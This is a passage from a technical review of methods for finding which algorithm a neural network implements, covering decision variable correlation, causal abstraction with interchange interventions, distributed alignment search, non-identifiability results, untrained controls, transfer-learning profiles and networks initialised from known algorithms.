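One response to these problems is to compare only the information that bears on a decision. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) proposed such a measure for classification tasks in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. They decode a decision about each input from each system's internal states, then correlate the two systems' decoded decisions across inputs. Because the measure compares decisions input by input, it can show whether two systems tend toward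 the same decisions on the same images, which their overall accuracies can't show.

The measure should be much less sensitive than RSA to several of the problems above. Spare units that carry irrelevant information add to the distances between hidden states, but a good decoder can ignore them. Giving a feature more variance doesn't make it count for more if the decoder can rescale it. If a researcher decoded the easy and hard features separately, the network trained on both would match the easy-only network on the easy feature and the hard-only network on the hard feature.

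Decision variable correlation ignores how a system reaches its decision. The two exclusive-or networks would have identical decoded decisions on all four inputs, even though their very low CKA shows that they store different intermediate information. The measure is therefore better suited to testing whether two systems make the same decisions than whether they follow the same algorithm. It also depends on the decoder, which may find information that the network never uses.

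For symmetric inputs, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point to another approach, which researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026. It uses the pullback metric, a measure of how far the hidden state moves when the input changes slightly. In the four-neuron ring, any input between two preferred directions activates exactly two neurons. If the input is at an angle a from one preferred direction, it is at 90° − a from the other. For a small step around the circle, the squared speed of the hidden state is

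sin² a + sin²(90° − a) = sin² a + cos² a = 1

This doesn't depend on a or φ, so a comparison based on small steps would treat all versions of the ring as the same. The versions looked different because RSA and CKA also include dot products between distant inputs. But to compare small steps, the researcher has to know which small changes to the input are possible and how common each input is. This is easy for points on a circle, but nobody has a complete description of the possible photographs or sentences.

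## Testing whether the network uses the algorithm

A surrogate that fits well, or a similarity score that favours one candidate algorithm, provides a hypothesis about how a network works. If the hypothesis is right, changing an intermediate result inside the network should change the output just as it would in the algorithm. Soulos and colleagues ran this kind of test when they used ROLE to edit stored commands. Causal abstraction extends the test to any algorithm with clearly named steps.

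### Swaps between runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out a method with three stages:

1. Write the candidate algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones.
2. Propose an alignment, which assigns each variable to a part of the network's hidden states.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Copy the chosen part from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue to the output.

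The third stage is an interchange intervention, which replaces some of the network's activations on one input with those from another input. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm to find out what the network should output if it uses that algorithm.

Their example is a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The candidate algorithm computes x + y, then adds z. Suppose the alignment assigns x + y to a group of hidden units called L. If the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6, the swap replaces the partial sum 3 with 9, so the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

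An output of 12 would show that the network uses L, but not that L holds x + y. Every digit in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so the output would be 12 if L held any two of the digits. The source 4, 6, 9 is a better choice. The table assumes that the network adds whatever L leaves out.

| What L holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
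| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short:

swap accuracy = (pairs where the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's) / (pairs tested)

Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer could test them all. If every swap of x + y and of z gave the predicted output, the algorithm would be a causal abstraction of the network. With larger networks, researchers can test only a sample. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the alignment on the tested pairs but doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

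Swap accuracy needs a baseline. If L held only x, 10% of swaps would still give the predicted output, because both inputs would happen to have the same y. For a network that answers yes or no, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

A single average can also hide a pattern in the failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes separating the inputs on which swaps work from those on which they fail, then looking for what distinguishes the two groups. The difference may reveal a variable missing from the algorithm. On a toy logic task, repeating this procedure recovered the full algorithm from scratch.

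Geiger and colleagues applied swaps to networks that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained several words like "every", "no" and "not", and a tree-shaped algorithm generated the correct labels by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. A network based on BERT got 88% of the test pairs right, and an LSTM got 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the tree but revealed no such structure in the LSTM. A probe that only decodes information from hidden states could not have shown whether a network followed the tree.

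*Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats several other techniques as special cases of the same theory. One is activation patching, which copies activations between runs to locate the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour.

### Variables spread over several units

A variable may not have any units of its own. Suppose the adding network has two hidden units, which hold s + z and s − z, where s = x + y, and the output equals the first unit. For the base 1, 2, 3, the units hold 6 and 0, and for the source 4, 6, 9, they hold 19 and 1. Copying the first unit's value from the source to the base gives an output of 19, and copying the second gives 6, but the algorithm predicts 10 + 3 = 13.

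The variable s is half the sum of the two units, and z is half their difference. If the researcher copies s = 10 from the source and keeps z = 3 from the base, the units become 13 and 7, and the output is 13, as predicted.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and other colleagues developed later, looks for such combinations automatically. It applies a mapping to the hidden state, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and reverses the mapping. Gradient descent adjusts the mapping so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version the mapping is a rotation, which can mix units but can't bend the space. This search makes the method much more powerful, but researchers are then training the mapping to pass the same test they will use as evidence.

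### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. Their first example was a network that computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each.

In the first, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute exclusive-or when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

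One unit can be interpreted as computing different logical functions because its activation can take more than two values. The first hidden unit of exclusive-or network 1, which counts the ones, has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. It computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as true, but AND if only those above 1.5 do.

In the second approach, the researchers started from an algorithm and searched for groups of units that passed every swap. They tried two of the 56 candidate formulas for exclusive-or on this network. Both passed, with a total of 159 different alignments that had perfect swap accuracy.

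The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because they treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. Exclusive-or also has only four inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so it has only 16 base–source pairs, which makes the test easier to pass than one with many more pairs. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone, so the ambiguity isn't limited to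 logic gates. And two different algorithms passed every swap on a single network, so a perfect score doesn't identify the algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the choice to one. They also discuss the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change a network's behaviour, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs, where the explanations may disagree.

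### Mappings that do the algorithm's work

The mapping between network and algorithm can also be too flexible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with two systems that take two pairs of items and answer 1 if both pairs match or neither does. The first system computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, and answers 1 if B₁ = B₂. The second stores D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer. It outputs D₂ and never uses D₁.

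Relabeling can make the second system look like the first. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. These labels are correct for every input. Now take a base input in which both pairs match, so that all four variables are 1, and copy B₁ = 0 from a source input whose first pair doesn't match. Under the first algorithm, the answer should be 0, because B₁ and B₂ now differ. In the second system, D₁ becomes 0. B₂ stays at 1 only if D₂ equals D₁, so the mapping also sets D₂ to 0, and the output is 0, as predicted.

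The swap succeeds even though the second system still ignores D₁, because the mapping itself carried out the last step of the algorithm when it changed the stored answer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen very generally. If any reversible mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

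- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- For every layer, some hidden state produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

The second condition matters because, if a hidden state still identifies the input, a complicated enough mapping can in effect look up the algorithm's answer and return a hidden state that produces it.

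The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They compared swaps of single units, rotations, and flexible non-linear mappings that are themselves neural networks. On a task much like the one above, swap accuracy in a trained network was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear mappings, but fell sharply in the third layer with rotations. A researcher who used only rotations might conclude that the network no longer stores the two comparisons there. Non-linear mappings also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

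They found the same problem in Pythia language models on a task Sun and Toneva also used, completing a sentence with the right name. The candidate algorithm determines which of two orders the names are in and picks the name accordingly. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with a non-linear mapping, swap accuracy was perfect for models of every size with random weights, none of which could do the task.

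One response is to restrict the mappings, for example to rotations. The Pythia experiments support this choice, since swap accuracy with rotations roughly followed the model's ability during training. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and a method that depends on this assumption can't test it. There is growing evidence that networks sometimes store variables in other ways. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and expect a trade-off between a mapping's simplicity and its accuracy.

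Another reply is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, swap accuracy was low, which suggests that the mapping had memorised facts about particular names. Testing on ordinary held-out sentences had not revealed this, so the test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in a way that is relevant to the algorithm.

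Philosophers faced a similar problem with human and animal minds. In the 1960s, some proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states. Critics replied that, with a suitable mapping, almost any system would count as carrying out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the mappings need limits, and argue that the best way to choose those limits is to ask which explanations generalise and predict.

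Stronger assumptions can sometimes give a unique answer. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a known algorithm can recover a causal abstraction when many low-level variables act through a few shared factors. The proof does not establish whether trained networks meet this condition closely enough for the result to apply.

### False matches with linear mappings

Restricting the mappings doesn't remove every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly. They then imagine adding a unit that records whether the sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing weights. The model can't use this unit, just as the double-first network couldn't use its spare unit for x + 1.

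Now consider the false hypothesis that the model uses "are" after feminine subjects. Suppose that the spare unit is −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine, and that another direction, which the model does use, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural:

| Hidden state | Gender | Number | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
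| Base after copying the sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The number direction has changed from singular to plural, so the model outputs "are", as the false hypothesis predicts. The mapping is only a rotation, and it works by combining a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

This hypothesis is easy to reject because, without a swap, the model correctly outputs "is" after "the woman". A false match would be much harder to notice if the hypothesis also predicted the ordinary outputs. Sutter and colleagues found such false matches in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings slightly more flexible than rotations.

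Sutter and colleagues are right that passing swaps is necessary but not sufficient for showing which algorithm a network uses. The gender mapping controls the verb even though the model's choice of verb never depended on gender. Some defenders of the method don't regard such cases as failures. In an earlier dispute about a similar illusion, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that an intervention is still useful if it lets people predict and control the output.

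### Explanations as answers to chosen questions

A later paper led by Méloux, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025), puts all of these methods into one framework. Meloux and colleagues treat every explanation as a surrogate model, whether it is a decision tree, a circuit or an algorithm with an alignment. Three choices define the task of finding one:

- the questions the surrogate has to answer, and how much weight each has
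- the forms the surrogate may take
- a measure of error.

The best explanation e is the one that minimises

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the measure of error. This generalises the formula for fitting a surrogate to a network's outputs, in which every question was "What is the output for this input?" A question can now also be "What would the output be if this unit were set to 1?" Swap accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are swaps, all equally weighted, and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

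The framework distinguishes four kinds of failure, which have different remedies:

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices in the analysis | A hypothesis fits the best of 40 layers by luck |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed form fits badly | None of McCoy and colleagues' role schemes fits their bidirectional network |
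| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different formulas for exclusive-or pass every swap |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe finds x + 1 in a spare unit, and the researcher concludes that the network uses it |

More data from the same tests and better statistics can reduce estimation error, but they can't fix non-identifiability, which occurs when two explanations predict the same results on all of those tests.

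Meloux and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a single input bit X into two units, A and B, and outputs "A or B". The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all correctly predict the network's output for each X. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because {A} and {B} are the same size and play identical roles. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1 while {B} predicts 0, which rules out {B}. Setting B to 1 instead rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}.

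Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In this example, it was obvious which question to add. In a large network, though, backup pathways may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

A researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The framework doesn't prevent this, but under it, researchers should report their choices so that readers can recognise them as assumptions. If several explanations remain, they should report all of them or describe what they have in common.

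Meloux and colleagues' framework makes explanations depend on the questions chosen, and someone who believes that a network has one true algorithm might object to this. They reply that this person needs identifiability more than anyone, because the evidence has to single out the true algorithm. They don't intend the framework for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

### Untrained controls

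To guard against explanations that would appear even in a network with random weights, Meloux and colleagues recommend running the whole analysis on many untrained networks and computing

p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of untrained networks)

If none of 20 untrained networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 untrained networks, the lowest possible p is about 0.01.

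They applied this test to three earlier types of finding. In the first, they trained a linear probe to predict whether a film review was positive or negative from BERT's hidden states. The probe did much better than guessing in every layer, but its results for each layer were statistically indistinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 versions of BERT with random weights. When the probe was trained to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, it did better on the trained model than on the untrained versions only in the middle layers.

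The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of this information comes from the identity of the words, which random layers preserve. Comparing against an untrained control therefore measures what training added, while comparing against guessing also counts information that was already in the input. The same distinction mattered in the easy condition of Markovian Circuit Tracing.

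The third finding was that a linear probe can predict the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160m. Meloux and colleagues tested this by randomising the model's later layers but keeping its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and a probe on the last random layer explained about 38%. The final layers of the real model did significantly better than the random ones, so they add some information about location, but much of it was already in the embeddings.

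Different controls test different things. Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters at all, while randomising only the later layers tests what those layers contribute. A partly trained network can show whether a structure appears at the same time as the ability it is supposed to explain. Several of these controls take little compute even for large models, because they don't require new training.

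An untrained control would also have revealed the problem with the non-linear mappings that matched an algorithm to random Pythia models. Meloux and colleagues nevertheless call this control a low bar. It can show that a result depends on training, but a wrong algorithm could also pass if it shared enough with the right one.

### How quickly a network learns related tasks

Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, proposed that the speed at which a network learns new tasks can reveal how it does a task it has already learned, without looking for the algorithm's steps inside the network. They call the pattern of speeds its transfer learning profile. The idea is similar to how people learn tennis faster if they already play badminton, because they can reuse part of what they know.

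Their first experiment used 2x + 2, the function of the double-first and add-first networks. Changing the task to 4x + 2 or 4x + 4 should be easier for one algorithm than the other:

| Current algorithm | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Double-first: multiply by 2, then add 2 | Multiply by 4 instead | Multiply by 4, and add 4 |
| Add-first: add 1, then multiply by 2 | Add 0.5, and multiply by 4 | Multiply by 4 instead |

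Researchers trained 100 networks with three small hidden layers to compute 2x + 2 for x between −50 and 50. They then retrained each network on six pairs of new functions, such as 4x + 2 and 4x + 4, or 20x + 2 and 20x + 20. They assigned an algorithm to a network if the results from at least five of the six pairs supported it. They classified 13 networks as double-first and 54 as add-first, and left 33 unassigned.

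Standard methods didn't find this division. RSA and CKA scores were no higher within the two groups than between them. A linear probe could decode both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from every layer, as expected, because both are linear functions of the input. The networks' weights differed only slightly between the groups, and accuracy on inputs outside the training range didn't predict a network's group.

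Morrison and colleagues ran similar experiments on image classifiers that had to sort four shapes into two groups. A network might have one detector for each group or one for each shape. A network with shape detectors should learn a new grouping faster. Of 60 networks trained on flat shapes, the method classified 29 as using group detectors and 24 as using shape detectors. For pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the figures were 20 and 36. A conference poster from May 2025, *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm*, describes a further experiment in which networks classified ellipses using either separate or joint detectors for area and roundness.

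The results are clearly not random: 67% of networks got a label in the first experiment, whereas only about 22% would if the result for each pair of functions were a coin toss. But all six pairs test nearly the same thing, whether the constant grows along with the slope. Anything that made one kind of change easier would therefore produce consistent results, whether or not it had to do with the network's algorithm.

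The count of changes also assumes that learning alters only one step, but gradient descent adjusts all the weights together. For example, the add-first network with one hidden unit multiplies by 1, adds 1 and then multiplies by 2. For inputs from −50 to 50, an error in the slope matters far more than an error in the constant, so the slope changes first. With small training steps, the two multipliers grow from 1 and 2 to about 1.67 and 2.40, which gives the required slope of 4. The constant is then 1 × 2.40, so the network computes roughly 4x + 2.4. This is closer to 4x + 2 than to 4x + 4, so the speed test would mislabel the network as double-first.

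Morrison and colleagues themselves raise a related difficulty. They built a small double-first network by hand and retrained it. With ordinary gradient descent, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, but when they added a penalty for differences between its weights, it learned 4x + 4 faster. The method therefore assigns two different algorithms to the same network, depending on the learning rule.

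They see two possible responses. One is to judge by the network's parts, in which case the method gave the wrong answer the second time. The other is to define using an algorithm in terms of learning speed, so that a network can use an algorithm without having parts that correspond to its steps. This second option changes the question. The learning rule plays no part in producing a fixed network's outputs, so an explanation of how the network produces them shouldn't depend on how it would learn later.

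The method may still help predict how a network will adapt, which testing on the original task would not reveal. It won't work on a system that no longer learns, and retraining the largest language models might take too much compute.

### Starting from a known algorithm

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by building a network around an algorithm they already understand. In October 2026, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, proposed choosing the starting weights so that the network carries out a known algorithm exactly, then training it without letting the weights move far. The training minimises

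loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ is the list of current weights, θ₀ is the list of starting weights, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from them. Designers have long based the layout of networks on algorithms, but ordinary training can move the weights so far that they no longer have a clear connection to the original steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on images of textures, such as fabric or stone. Their algorithm was the scattering transform, which compares an image with small wave patterns of different sizes and directions and keeps the strength of each match. It then repeats the process on the results and averages over the image. These averages are useful because two pictures of the same material differ in detail but have similar statistics.

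On four image collections, the network outperformed all the alternatives when training data was very scarce. With more data it remained competitive on three of them, but another design overtook it on the collection least like textures. Networks that stayed closer to their starting weights tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance. This agrees with a bound proved by Zhang and colleagues. Its main term is proportional to R/√M, where R is the distance the weights may move and M is the number of training examples, so halving R or quadrupling M halves that term.

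After training, the network's filters still looked like wave patterns, which suggests that the original description is still roughly right. But the distance between two networks' weights is an unreliable guide to whether they use the same algorithm. For example, changing one output weight of exclusive-or network 1 from −2 to −1 makes it compute "or" instead. That is a distance of only 1, which would seem negligible in a network with millions of weights.

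Swaps offer a more direct way to keep a network close to an algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method in which the researcher chooses in advance which part of the network should hold each variable, makes swaps during training, and trains the network to give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The weights can change by any amount as long as the chosen parts keep their roles. Because the researcher fixes the alignment, a flexible mapping can't perform the algorithm's computation in place of the network.

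Both kinds of training can produce networks whose algorithm is at least partly known, and researchers can use these networks to check other methods. Sun and Toneva similarly used networks trained to follow written programs to check congruity. Neither kind of training reveals what an existing network does.
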